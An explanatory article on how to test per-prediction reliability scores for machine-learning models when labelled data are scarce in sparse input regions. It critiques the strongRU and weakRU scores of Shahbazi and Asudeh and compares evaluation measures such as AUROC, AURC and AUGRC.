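# Testing reliability scores where true labels are scarce

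## Why reliability scores are hard to test

A reliability score is a number meant to indicate how likely a machine-learning model's prediction is to be wrong. People who act on individual predictions use these scores to decide which ones to follow and which to check first. A hospital can send a scan to a radiologist when the score for the automatic diagnosis is poor, and a lender can pass an unusual application to a human analyst. Rabanser (2025) discusses both cases in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a study of selective prediction, in which a model can abstain when its prediction looks too risky.

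Models are usually judged by their accuracy, which is an average over many cases and so does not help with decisions about a single case. Shahbazi and Asudeh (2024), in *Reliability evaluation of individual predictions*, give the example of a bank whose model predicts that an applicant has a poor chance of repaying a loan. The model has a good record on average, but the banker has to decide about this particular applicant. If the model is right about 95 applicants in every 100, the banker cannot tell from that figure which five it is wrong about. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, point out that a low average error on held-out data does not guarantee reliable predictions once the incoming data differ from the training data. Even without such a change, a model with a low average error can make large errors on some types of input.

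The obvious way to test a reliability score is to collect predictions along with the correct answers and check whether the bad scores fall on the incorrect predictions. This works well enough for ordinary inputs, but there are hardly any correct answers for the inputs where a warning matters most.

### Terms

A model is a function that takes an input and returns a prediction. A learning algorithm fits the model to training examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a loan applicant's age, income and debts, with a label, such as whether the applicant repaid the loan. The task is called classification if the labels are categories and regression if they are quantities, such as house prices.

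A query point is a new input for which someone asks the model for a prediction. The query space is the set of all possible inputs, whether or not they ever occur. Shahbazi and Asudeh construct it by taking every combination of attribute values, so the query space of a loan model may well include a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of credit history. A dense region of this space contains many training examples, and a sparse region contains few or none.

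The true label, or ground truth, is the correct answer for an input. A label oracle is any source that returns a label for whatever input it receives, whether or not that label is correct. A written rule, a public database, a paid annotator and another model can all serve as label oracles, and some of them are wrong fairly often.

### Confidence, intervals and detectors

Several familiar tools resemble reliability scores, and some can be used as one. The closest is the model's own confidence. A classifier normally produces a probability for each class, and its confidence is the largest of these. But this number comes from the same fitting process whose soundness is in doubt.

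Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of neural network can give one class a probability near 100% on inputs far from its training data. The units of a ReLU network output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function on each. A straight line away from the origin eventually enters a region that extends to infinity, and stays there. Inside that region, the outputs for the different classes grow at different rates, the gap between them widens without limit, and the formula that converts outputs into probabilities pushes the top class towards 100%. Under a mild condition, this happens in almost every direction. The theorem does not apply directly to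 images, since pixel values have a ceiling. It also does not hold for every architecture. Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on distance to the training examples, give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%. The best-known method with a guarantee is conformal prediction. In its simplest form, the analyst holds back part of the labelled data, measures the model's errors on it, and makes the interval just wide enough to cover the required share of those errors. The guarantee needs almost no assumptions beyond the new inputs coming from the same source as the old ones, but it again holds only on average over query points. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues,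 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose 95% intervals might never contain the true value for patients under 25, as long as higher coverage for older patients keeps the average at 95%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives a similar example for skin disease, where a 90% guarantee across 95% white and 5% black patients can mean 92% coverage for the first group and 62% for the second. *Marginally Useful* (2026) quotes a 2014 remark by Lei and Wasserman that intervals valid on average are too wide where data are dense and too narrow where they are sparse.

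Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each input separately. Barber and colleagues recall a proof that, without further assumptions, any method that achieves this produces intervals of infinite expected length at almost every point (for inputs that vary continuously). Their own theorem shows that a weaker guarantee also requires much more conservative intervals. To promise 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, a method can do essentially no better than give everyone 99.5% intervals. Calibrating region by region helps in practice, and *Self-Organized Conformal Prediction* (Berthier, Shokry and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reduced coverage gaps on all ten datasets tested. But the shortage of labels in sparse regions is a problem for intervals too, because in the strictest version of that paper's method, a region with fewer than nine labelled calibration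 points gets an infinite 90% interval.

An out-of-distribution detector judges whether an input comes from a different source than the training data did. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) doubt that popular detectors do this. Detectors built on a trained classifier measure how unusual the classifier's internal features are or how undecided it is between its classes, but a classifier trained on cars and trucks may confidently label a dog a truck. The paper also distinguishes between inputs from a new source and outliers, which are rare inputs from the original source. Detecting a new source doesn't establish that a prediction is wrong, since a model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about an ordinary one.

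Some tests treat unfamiliar inputs as errors by convention. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a joint measure that counts every accepted out-of-distribution input as a failure. This removes the need for true labels outside the training distribution, and it is sensible when the input belongs to no known class, such as an aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. It would be a poor way to test a score for loan predictions, because an applicant with an odd profile still either repays or does not, and the model may predict which correctly. If the test counted every such prediction as wrong, a score could do well by detecting odd profiles, even if it did not detect actual errors.

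### Density and local fit

Many reliability scores use the training data around the query point rather than the model's confidence, and most of these are based on two ideas. Schulam and Saria state these ideas as criteria and credit them to work by Leonard and colleagues in 1992. Under the density criterion, a prediction is reliable if the training data contain examples similar to the input. Under the local fit criterion, it is reliable if the model has small error on those examples.

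Neither close neighbours nor good local fit is enough alone. A query point may have hundreds of close neighbours on which the model does badly, as happens where the classes overlap. Or the model may fit the nearest examples perfectly, but they may be too far away for its errors on them to indicate much about the query point. Local fit is also a weak test when the errors come from the training set itself. A model flexible enough to memorise its training examples has almost no error on any of them, so every query point meets the local-fit criterion, taken literally.

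A toy case from Shahbazi and Asudeh shows the two ideas at work. Points with two features follow a bell-shaped distribution, and the true classes are the inside and the outside of a circle. A classifier trained on a sample draws a line between the classes instead, and still gets more than 90% of a random test set right. One query point sits among many training examples that all share its predicted label, and there is no reason to distrust that prediction. Another has just as many neighbours, but their labels are mixed. Two more lie far from all the data, with their few distant neighbours in agreement. The classifier is wrong about one of these and right about the other, by luck. Lack of density is the only warning sign for the remote pair, and it cannot tell the lucky prediction from the unlucky one. All it can indicate is that the training data offer no support for either. (Their own scores,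 strongRU and weakRU, combine sparsity with disagreement among neighbouring labels, a close relative of local fit.)

Both criteria depend on what counts as "similar". A simple measure is the straight-line distance between inputs. Schulam and Saria object that this ignores the model, which may treat two distant inputs as alike, so their score derives similarity from the fitted model. The criteria have some practical support. *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* (2024) used poor local fit to identify suspect weather forecasts, and the typical error of those forecasts was 0.6 to 1.5 times greater than average. In the same study, more complex density measures did no better than a simple distance along one main feature.

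### Where the labels run out

Schulam and Saria tested their score on eight benchmark regression datasets. As is usual, they split each dataset at random into training and test examples, repeating this twenty times, and checked how well the score separated large errors from small ones. It beat the alternatives on most datasets, though no score did much better than guessing on the power plant dataset. These results are good evidence about query points like those already in the data, but a random split can provide very little evidence about any others.

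Reliability scores built on the density criterion are hard to test because they give their most severe warnings in sparse regions, where inputs seldom occur. A random test set comes from the same distribution as the training set, so it also contains few inputs from those regions, leaving the tester with little data to check the warnings. Shahbazi and Asudeh had this problem with their own scores. They write that a full evaluation needs query points spread uniformly over the query space, and therefore a label oracle for all of them, and that real datasets with a public oracle of that kind are hard to find.

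A small calculation gives the scale of the problem. Suppose inputs have two independent features, each following a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that an input lies farther than r from the centre is then

$$P(R > r) = e^{-r^2/2}.$$

For r = 4 this is exp(−8), or 0.034%, about one input in 3,000. A training set of 1,000 examples will usually contain none that far out, so any sensible density score should mark the whole area as suspect. A random test set of 6,400 will contain about two, and roughly one such test set in eight will contain none. With two points, the observed error rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A hundred points would be enough to estimate the error rate to within about ten percentage points either way, but collecting them by random draws would take about 298,000 labels, nearly all of them for inputs near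 the centre.

The table shows the same calculation for three distances. The last column uses 6,400 points spread evenly over the square from −5 to 5 on both features, instead of the random test set.

| Distance from centre | Share of random inputs | Expected in a random test set of 6,400 | Random labels needed for 100 such points | Expected in a uniform sample of 6,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beyond 3 | 1.1% | 71 | 9,000 | 4,590 |
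| beyond 4 | 0.034% | 2 | 298,000 | 3,180 |
| beyond 5 | 0.0004% | 0.02 | 27 million | 1,370 |

A random sample of 6,400 labels is still enough to estimate average performance well. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) notes that on the order of ln(1/δ)/α² fresh labelled examples suffice to evaluate any score function to accuracy α, where δ is the tolerated chance of failure. This holds for any distribution, however rare some inputs are. For a simple average such as an error rate, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 1.7 percentage points for 6,400 labels, with 95% confidence. But the area beyond radius 4 holds only 0.034% of the inputs, a fiftieth of that margin. If a model were wrong about all of them and a reliability score rated all of those predictions as excellent, the effect on the average would be too small to detect.

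The uniform sample has plenty of points where they are needed, about 3,180 of them beyond radius 4, and a random number generator can easily produce more. But nobody has recorded labels for these generated inputs, and some could never be labeled. For example, a bank learns whether an applicant repays only by lending the money and waiting. It cannot do this for a generated applicant who is nineteen and has thirty years of credit history, because no such person can exist.

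The labels have to come from a source other than a random sample of past cases. The tester can write the rule that assigns labels and use it to label any possible input. A generative model can produce artificial labelled inputs, or a model fitted to real data can label any inputs the tester chooses. If a very large labelled dataset contains some rare inputs, the tester can draw small training sets from it and put the rare inputs in the test set. For some tasks, an outside service such as an elevation database or an annotation firm can supply labels on request.

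## Two scores built from neighbouring training examples

Shahbazi and Asudeh compute strongRU and weakRU (RU stands for representation and uncertainty) from the training data alone, without looking at the model. For each query point, they score from 0 to 1 how isolated it is from the training examples and how much the labels of its nearest neighbours disagree. strongRU is high only if both numbers are high, while weakRU is high if either one is. They describe a high strongRU as a red flag, meaning the user should ignore the prediction or treat it with extra caution. They describe a high weakRU as a yellow flag, which the user may disregard when the decision is less critical.

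### Isolation

The calculation starts with the neighbourhood radius, the distance from the query point to its k-th nearest training example. The default is k = 10. A large radius means a sparse region, but what counts as large varies from one dataset to another. Shahbazi and Asudeh therefore compute the radius of every training example as well, and rank the query point's radius ρ among them:

$$r = \frac{\text{number of training examples with radius} \le \rho}{n},$$

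where n is the size of the training set. A rank of 0.5 is typical, and a rank of 1 means that no training example is more isolated than the query point.

To turn the rank into a probability, the user has to estimate what share c of the training examples are outliers. If the user knew that the share was exactly 10%, every query point ranked above 0.9 would count as an outlier. But the 10% is only an estimate, and a sharp cutoff would treat two nearly identical query points in opposite ways. So the cutoff gets a normal distribution, with mean μ = 1 − c and a standard deviation σ that reflects how unsure the user is. The outlier probability Po is the chance that the cutoff lies at or below the query point's rank:

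$$P_o = \Phi\left(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

The paper works through an example with ten training points, two features and k = 2. The query point is at (0.81, 0.76), and its two nearest neighbours are at (0.61, 0.58) and (0.55, 0.64). The neighbourhood radius is the distance to the second of these, 0.286. The radii of the ten training points run from 0.082 to 0.372, and only the largest exceeds 0.286, so the rank is 0.9. With σ = 0.1 and a user's estimate of 20% for the outlier share (μ = 0.8), Po is Φ(1), or 0.84. Po depends heavily on that estimate, since 10% would have given Φ(0), or 0.5.

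### Disagreement among the neighbours

The second number, Pu, measures how mixed the labels are among the same k neighbours. For a task with two classes, Shahbazi and Asudeh use the entropy

$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where p is the share of neighbours with one of the two labels. The entropy is 0 if all the neighbours agree and 1 if they split evenly. It rises steeply at first: with ten neighbours, a single dissenter already gives 0.47, and three give 0.88.

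With more than two classes, the entropy can exceed 1. For regression, the measure is the residual sum of squares (the sum of the squared differences between the neighbours' values and their mean), which has no upper limit. In both cases, the method ranks the query point's entropy or residual sum of squares among those of the training examples and applies the normal curve again. The curve's mean comes from the user's estimate of how many training examples lie in uncertain regions.

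The paper is not consistent about the two-class case. Its formula takes the entropy itself as Pu, but its pseudocode ranks the entropy there too. The difference can be large. Suppose that 95% of training examples have neighbours that all agree, and so does the query point. Its entropy is 0, and the direct version gives Pu = 0. In the ranked version, 95% of the training values are no larger than 0, so the rank is 0.95 and Pu comes out at 0.69 with the default settings, for a query point whose neighbours are unanimous. (This follows from the printed definition of the rank. A search that stopped at the first of the tied values would put Pu near 0.)

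### Combining the two

The scores treat Po and Pu as the probabilities of two independent events, "the query point is an outlier" and "the query point is in an uncertain region". strongRU is the probability of both, and weakRU is the probability of at least one:

$$\text{strongRU} = P_o \times P_u$$

$$\text{weakRU} = P_o + P_u - P_o \times P_u$$

The ten-point example has no labels, but with two neighbours and two classes, the neighbours' labels must either agree or disagree. If they agree, the entropy is 0, so strongRU is 0 and weakRU is 0.84. If they disagree, the entropy is 1, so strongRU is 0.84 and weakRU is 1.

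### A ceiling far from the data

The default settings are μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.1. The rank is a share, so it cannot exceed 1, and Po therefore cannot exceed Φ((1 − 0.9)/0.1) = Φ(1) ≈ 0.84.

| Rank of the query point's radius | Po at the default settings |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00003 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 1 (as isolated as the most isolated training example, or more) | 0.84 |

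The value of 0.84 comes from the normal curve, because about 16% of the curve lies above a rank of 1, where the share of outliers would have to be negative. Cutting off that tail would raise the maximum to 1, but Po would still be flat beyond the data, because ranking discards the distances. In the ten-point example, a query point with a radius of 0.4 and one with a radius of 400 both have rank 1 and therefore the same Po.

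This matters for a test set spread evenly over the query space. With 1,000 training examples from the previous section's two-feature bell curve, a rough calculation suggests that nearly all of the 1,370 test points expected beyond distance 5 would have the maximum Po. A point just beyond the data would then get the same warning for isolation as one very far away, and only Pu could distinguish between them. If models get steadily worse with distance in this region, neither score can reflect it.

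The ceiling also leaves the top of the strongRU scale empty. The highest possible value is 0.84 if Pu is the entropy itself, and 0.71 if Pu is ranked and so has the same ceiling as Po. Shahbazi and Asudeh present their results as bar charts over score ranges of width 0.1, and they explain in a footnote that a range without query points appears as a 0. On a chart of error rates, an empty range therefore looks like one with no errors.

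### Are the two parts independent?

Multiplying Po by Pu gives the probability of both events only if the events are independent. Shahbazi and Asudeh state without argument that they are in an earlier preprint, where they call the scores SDT and WDT. In the journal version, they support the claim with an analogy to a bag of biased coins in pairs, where a coin that favours heads usually has a partner that does too. Suppose one coin in a drawn pair lands heads with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.75. The biases are correlated across the bag, but the result of one toss doesn't affect the other. In the same way, they argue, choosing a query point fixes Po and Pu, and the two events are then independent even if sparse regions are often mixed ones.

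The argument does answer the objection it was meant for. If sparse regions also tend to be mixed, more query points will have both a high Po and a high Pu, but this doesn't make the product wrong for any of them.

The two events are not necessarily independent for a given query point. Two coin tosses are separate, but a query point's radius and its neighbours' labels are already fixed, and only the positions of the two cutoffs are left to chance. Multiplying the two probabilities therefore assumes that the user's errors in estimating the outlier share and the uncertain share are independent. A user who thinks the dataset is cleaner than it is may well underestimate both, and then the product is too low. For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.75, the product is 0.60, but without independence the probability of both events could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.75. For two probabilities of 0.5, the product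 is 0.25 and the range is 0 to 0.5. When Pu is the raw entropy, there is no second cutoff, and it is hard to say which event would have a probability of 0.88 when the entropy is 0.88.

The two parts also have a more practical link. In a sparse region, the ten nearest neighbours cover a wide area and can easily fall on both sides of a class boundary, even if all the labels close to the query point would be the same. A large radius can therefore raise Pu as well as Po.

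Shahbazi and Asudeh write that the correlation in their experiments was "very minimal, if not zero", but they give no figure. Research on neural networks has often found a similar pair of quantities hard to separate: uncertainty due to noise in the labels and uncertainty due to missing knowledge. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports that estimates of the two from a deep ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, were almost perfectly correlated on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Some of this overlap may lie in the data. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found rank correlations of up to 0.45 between estimates of missing knowledge and the true ambiguity of ImageNet labels. These figures come from other methods and are weak evidence of how strongly Po and Pu are correlated, but they are a reason to measure the correlation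 on each new dataset. If Po and Pu do rise together, error can increase with strongRU even though only one of them is related to error. A tester can check for this by comparing Po and Pu with the errors separately.

A different derivation gives a reason to multiply that does not depend on independence. Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, consider a classifier that estimates the probability of a label by averaging the labels of nearby training examples. For large samples, the variance of the error in this average is

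$$\tau^2 = \frac{C}{N}\cdot\frac{v}{p},$$

where v is the variance of the labels at the query point, p is the density of the data there, N is the number of training examples, and C is a constant that depends on how the average weights the neighbours. Noisy labels do more damage where there are few of them to average, so label noise is multiplied by sparsity. This formula has no ceiling either. If the density falls to a hundredth, the typical error τ becomes ten times as large.

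But the formula covers only the noise in the average, not the possibility that distant neighbours follow a different rule from the query point. If all the neighbours agree, the estimated variance v is 0, and so is τ, however far away they are. Kotelevskii and colleagues measure total uncertainty as the chance that even the best possible classifier would be wrong, plus a multiple of τ. Both terms come out at 0 when the neighbours are unanimous. Taken literally, their measure would therefore not flag a remote query point with unanimous neighbours, like the two remote points in the previous section's toy case. weakRU does flag such a point, because sparsity alone raises the score, but strongRU does not.

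The product is therefore a sensible way to find query points that are both isolated and in mixed surroundings. But the independence argument is too weak to justify reading a strongRU of 0.6 as a 60% probability, and even if the argument were sound, strongRU would not be the probability of an error.

### Settings and limits

The user has to choose k, the outlier share c, the uncertain share and the two standard deviations. For k and c, Shahbazi and Asudeh adapt a procedure from *Automatic Hyperparameter Tuning Method for Local Outlier Factor* (Xu, Kakde and Chaudhuri, 2019), which proposed it for a different measure of isolation. For each candidate pair of k and c, the procedure treats the share c of training examples with the largest radii as outliers and compares them with the same number of examples with the next-largest radii. It looks for the k that gives the largest difference in average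 log radius between the two groups, relative to the spread. Choosing c takes a further step because these differences are not directly comparable across values of c.

Xu and colleagues call their method a heuristic. On three small datasets, its settings gave F1 scores (a combined measure of missed and false detections) within 0.01 of the best on the grid they tried. But those tests measured anomaly detection, not how well a model's errors can be predicted. The local outlier factor also compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. The plain radius doesn't, so an ordinary member of a loose cluster can have a larger radius than a stray point just outside a tight cluster.

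To choose the uncertain share, Shahbazi and Asudeh sort the training examples by the disagreement around them and look for the point where the curve drops sharply. In their experience, this happens at around 10 to 15% of the examples. They offer no procedure for choosing the standard deviations, although these affect the highest possible Po, which is Φ(c/σ). At c = 10%, this maximum is 0.98 for σ = 0.05 and 0.69 for σ = 0.2. A user who believes that 1% of the training examples are outliers, and keeps σ at 0.1, gets a maximum of 0.54. A cleaner training set therefore leads to weaker warnings about points outside it, which seems odd.

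Shahbazi and Asudeh acknowledge that the user must supply these shares and spreads, and that the normal curve is an assumption. Distances between raw texts or pixels mean little, so for text and images the method needs embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each item, and the scores can be no better than the embeddings. For users who cannot consult the training data at prediction time, another version replaces the search for neighbours with two regression models that estimate the radius and the entropy. Training these accurately can take a very large number of generated query points. Because the scores do not depend on the model making the predictions, Shahbazi and Asudeh recommend using them alongside methods that examine that model.

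### The prediction to test

A query point has the same strongRU and weakRU whether the prediction comes from a logistic regression or a neural network. If two models disagree about a yes-or-no label, one is right and the other is wrong, but both predictions have the same scores. The scores therefore cannot identify individual errors, and Shahbazi and Asudeh claim only that predictions are more likely to be wrong where the scores are higher. They count a test as successful if the scores correlate strongly with the model's performance, which they expect for any type of model. As the scores increase, accuracy should fall in classification and squared error should grow in regression.

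## What a test of a reliability score has to show

There are several ways to measure whether errors become more common as a reliability score rises, and the same score can look excellent on one measure and mediocre on another. To compare them, suppose a test set contains 10,000 predictions, with 1,000 in each tenth of the score scale. The error rate climbs evenly from 2% in the lowest tenth to 20% in the highest, so the overall error rate is 11%.

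### Error by score range

The simplest test sorts the predictions into score ranges and computes the model's performance in each, as Shahbazi and Asudeh do in their bar charts. A user can then estimate how likely a prediction is to be wrong from its score. In the invented example, a prediction in the worst range has a 20% chance of being wrong, so four out of five such predictions are right.

The bars don't show how many predictions are behind each one, so a range with five query points looks as well supported as a range with 5,000. The charts also show empty ranges as zeros, so when the measure is accuracy, an empty range looks like one where every prediction was wrong.

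The result of a test also depends on the performance measure. For each classification dataset, Shahbazi and Asudeh chose among accuracy, F1, the false positive rate and the false negative rate after seeing the results, based on which seemed to describe the model best. These measures can differ widely. F1 ignores correctly identified negatives, so in a range with 98 negatives and two positives, a model that labels everything negative has an accuracy of 98% and an F1 of 0. On one of their synthetic datasets, F1 fell to nearly zero for strongRU between 0.5 and 0.6, which they take as confirmation that strongRU is a red flag. But F1 alone cannot show how much of the fall came from a shortage of positives in that range.

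For its text and handwritten-digit datasets, the paper reports that accuracy stayed above 95% in all cases, and it plots only the false positive rate. If accuracy was above 95% even in the highest score ranges, the scores may well rank the risks correctly on these datasets, but a user who ignored every high-scoring prediction would mostly be ignoring correct ones.

### Correlation across ranges

Shahbazi and Asudeh summarise the bars in one number, the Pearson correlation between the score ranges and the model's performance in them. This correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear trend.

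| Dataset | What the model predicts | Performance measure | strongRU | weakRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | income above $50,000 | accuracy | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| Adult | income above $50,000 | false positive rate | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Road network | altitude | mean squared error | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| House sales | price | mean squared error | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Diamonds | price | mean squared error | 0.78 | 0.88 |

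All ten correlations have the expected sign, and neither score is consistently better than the other. But these are correlations between range averages, which are normally much higher than correlations between single predictions. In the invented example, the correlation across ranges is exactly 1. If each of the 10,000 predictions is counted separately, as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the correlation with the range number is only 0.18. Averaging removes the variation within each range, which is most of the variation a user faces with a single prediction.

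The correlations also rest on very few points, since score ranges of width 0.1 give ten at most. With ten ranges, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.73 runs from about 0.19 to 0.93. For strongRU in a regression task, the default settings cap the score at 0.71, which leaves eight ranges and widens the interval to 0.05 to 0.95. These intervals are rough, because the formula assumes the points are independent draws from a bell-shaped population, and score ranges are not. Shahbazi and Asudeh shifted the range boundaries and saw no meaningful change, which makes an accident of binning less likely but adds no new query points.

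A Pearson correlation can understate how useful a score is, or show a relation that doesn't exist. If the error rate is flat over nine ranges and jumps in the tenth, the correlation is only 0.52, although such a score would be very useful. If accuracy is 95% in eight ranges and two empty ranges are counted as 0, the correlation is −0.70, even though score and accuracy are unrelated. The footnote about zeros applies to the charts, and a correlation should leave empty ranges out.

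### Telling errors from correct predictions

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, does not use ranges. For error detection, it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a worse score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1 and a useless one has 0.5. The invented example has an AUROC of 0.67, which seems to describe that score more fairly than a correlation of 1 does.

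AUROC requires a yes-or-no definition of error, so for house prices the tester first has to decide how large a miss counts as an error. It also doesn't measure how often the model is wrong. This can mislead when a confidence method changes the classifier itself, as Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. A method that makes the classifier worse may raise its own AUROC by adding errors that are easy to spot. In their experiments, ConfidNet, an add-on network trained to estimate a classifier's confidence, had a higher AUROC on two standard image collections than a method that averages many runs with random units switched off. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and it did better than ConfidNet when Jaeger and colleagues counted both accuracy and error detection.

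strongRU and weakRU leave the model alone, so a comparison between them on one fixed model is safe from this problem. A comparison across models isn't. A model that fails badly in sparse regions can give weakRU a higher AUROC than a better model would.

### Error among the retained predictions

A user with a reliability score will probably drop the most doubtful predictions and act on the rest. The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the retained predictions (risk) against the share retained (coverage). In the invented example, keeping the half of the predictions with the highest reliability scores cuts the error rate from 11% to 6%. With a perfect score, the user could cut it to zero by dropping only 11% of the predictions.

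The tester can read the curve at one point or average over all of it. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, reports how many predictions the model can keep while its risk stays below a chosen target. The usual average is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. With N predictions in order from most to least trusted, and $e_i = 1$ if the i-th is wrong and 0 otherwise,

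$$R_k=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_i,\qquad \text{AURC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}R_k.$$

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure for error detection because it reflects both the model's accuracy and the quality of the ranking. Two years later, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the earlier paper, argued against AURC because it gives too much weight to errors near the top of the ranking. An error in first place counts in every R, and at the start there are few other predictions to dilute it. With 1,000 predictions, an error in first place adds about eleven times as much to AURC as one in the middle.

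Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of retained errors by all predictions instead of the retained ones. An error in first place then counts twice as much as one in the middle. For yes-or-no errors, it depends only on AUROC and the model's accuracy a:

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

The result is the share of all predictions that are both wrong and retained, averaged over all cutoffs. In the invented example it is 3.9%, compared with 5.5% for a random ranking and 0.6% for a perfect one.

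The choice between AURC and AUGRC can change which method scores best. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and the top three changed on five of them when AUGRC replaced AURC. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one method had a better AURC than another that had both a more accurate classifier and a better ranking. The second method made 446 errors, but most of the harm to its AURC came from a handful near the top of its ranking, on images with ambiguous or incorrect labels. Anyone testing with cheap labels should therefore be especially careful with AURC.

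*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) still uses a version of AURC, to emphasise confident errors, and reports that the two measures rank methods similarly (a rank correlation of 0.91). That is reasonable for a user who will act only on the most trusted predictions. But any single area can hide how a method performs at the cutoff in use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a method that had a favourable area because it did well at 50 to 70% coverage, although it was worse than its rival at 80%. The curve is also least dependable at its left end, where few predictions remain. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) notes that part of the curve may be missing as coverage approaches zero, and that the area varies more from run to run when the training sample is small.

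A test also needs a rule for ordering tied scores. In the version of strongRU that uses the entropy directly, every query point with unanimous neighbours has a score of exactly 0, so a large part of the test set may be tied for first place. *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages over random orders within each tied group, so the order of the data file doesn't affect the result. Rounding can also create ties in a rival score. Jaeger and colleagues found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounded many high confidences to exactly 1. For one classifier on CIFAR-10, this lowered the AUROC of its confidence from 0.95 to 0.86.

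### The test population

All these measures average over the test set, so their values depend on the distribution its query points come from, called the test population. Suppose a model is wrong on 40% of the inputs farther than 4 from the centre of the first section's two-feature bell curve and on 5% of the rest, and a crude reliability score flags exactly the inputs beyond 4. The table compares a uniform sample over the square from −5 to 5 with deployment, where inputs follow the bell curve.

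| | Uniform sample | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs beyond 4 | 49.7% | 0.034% |
| Overall error rate | 22% | 5.01% |
| Share of all errors that lie beyond 4 | 89% | 0.27% |
| AUROC of the crude score | 0.75 | 0.501 |

The model and the score are the same in both columns. A tester who used the uniform sample would conclude that the score catches most errors, but in deployment it would catch about one in 370. Both results are correct, but for different populations. The uniform result is relevant to a user who wants a warning whenever a strange input arrives, even if such inputs are rare.

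Changing the weights doesn't affect claims about a particular query point, because the chance of an error there doesn't depend on how often the point occurs. Errors also remain more common beyond 4 than within 4, provided that every point beyond 4 is riskier than every point within 4. The overall error rate, the AUROC, the risk-coverage curve and the share of errors caught all depend on the weights.

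Even the 40% error rate from the uniform sample may not hold for inputs drawn from the bell curve. Suppose the error rate is 25% between distances 4 and 5 and 60% beyond 5. In the uniform sample, 43% of the points beyond 4 are also beyond 5, which gives the average of 40%. On the bell curve, only about 1% of the points beyond 4 are also beyond 5, so a user who receives a flagged input should expect an error rate of about 25%. The error rate can change in the same way within any score range that mixes mildly unusual inputs with extreme ones.

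If the tester knows both distributions, reweighting can convert one result into the other without new labels. In this example, 6,400 uniform points estimate the average error in deployment about as precisely as 800 random ones. But the reweighted average again gives the area beyond 4 a weight of only 0.034%, so it can't replace separate results for that area.

Shahbazi and Asudeh report correlations from different kinds of test set. The road network test set is uniform over the query space, while the test sets for Adult, house sales and diamonds are samples with the outliers moved into them. So strongRU's correlation of 0.91 on house sales, compared with 0.73 on the road network, is not evidence that it works better on house sales.

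Weighting can greatly change a test's result. *Representable but Unlearned* (Khodagholi and Yousefi, 2026) tests models that predict how well chemically modified siRNA (short RNA molecules that silence genes) will work. One source supplies 66% of its main benchmark. The paper measures success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average of the test labels. On one version of the test, a neural network had an R² of +0.005 when every row counted equally and −0.33 when every group of related studies counted equally.

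### Controls

A test should compare the score with a method known to be useless. The easiest is random retention, in which the tester repeatedly keeps as many predictions as the score kept, chosen at random, and records the error rate each time. On average, this rate equals the overall error rate at any coverage, but small samples vary a lot. If the overall rate is 11% and the tester keeps 100 predictions at random, about 95% of the draws have an error rate between 5% and 17%, so a score that reached 6% on 100 retained predictions would have shown little. With 1,000 retained from a much larger test set, the range is 9% to 13%, and 6% would be convincing.

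A constant score gives the same expected results as random retention, with an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUGRC of half the error rate. Testing one is mainly a way to check the code. If a constant score appears to do better than chance, the program is probably breaking ties by file order. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) reports a proposal to put AURC on a common scale between random and perfect rankings, since the raw value depends on the dataset and the model.

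Neither control shows whether the retained cases were simply easy. To check that, the tester has to run a trivial predictor, such as one that always predicts the average, on the same cases. Suppose the low-scoring houses in a test set have prices with a standard deviation of $100,000, and the model's typical error on them is $80,000. For the high-scoring houses, the standard deviation is $400,000 and the typical error is $320,000. The model's squared error is sixteen times larger for the high-scoring houses, so a chart of error against score would rise steeply. But the squared error of a predictor that gives each group its own average price is also sixteen times larger, so the model's relative advantage over it is the same in both groups.

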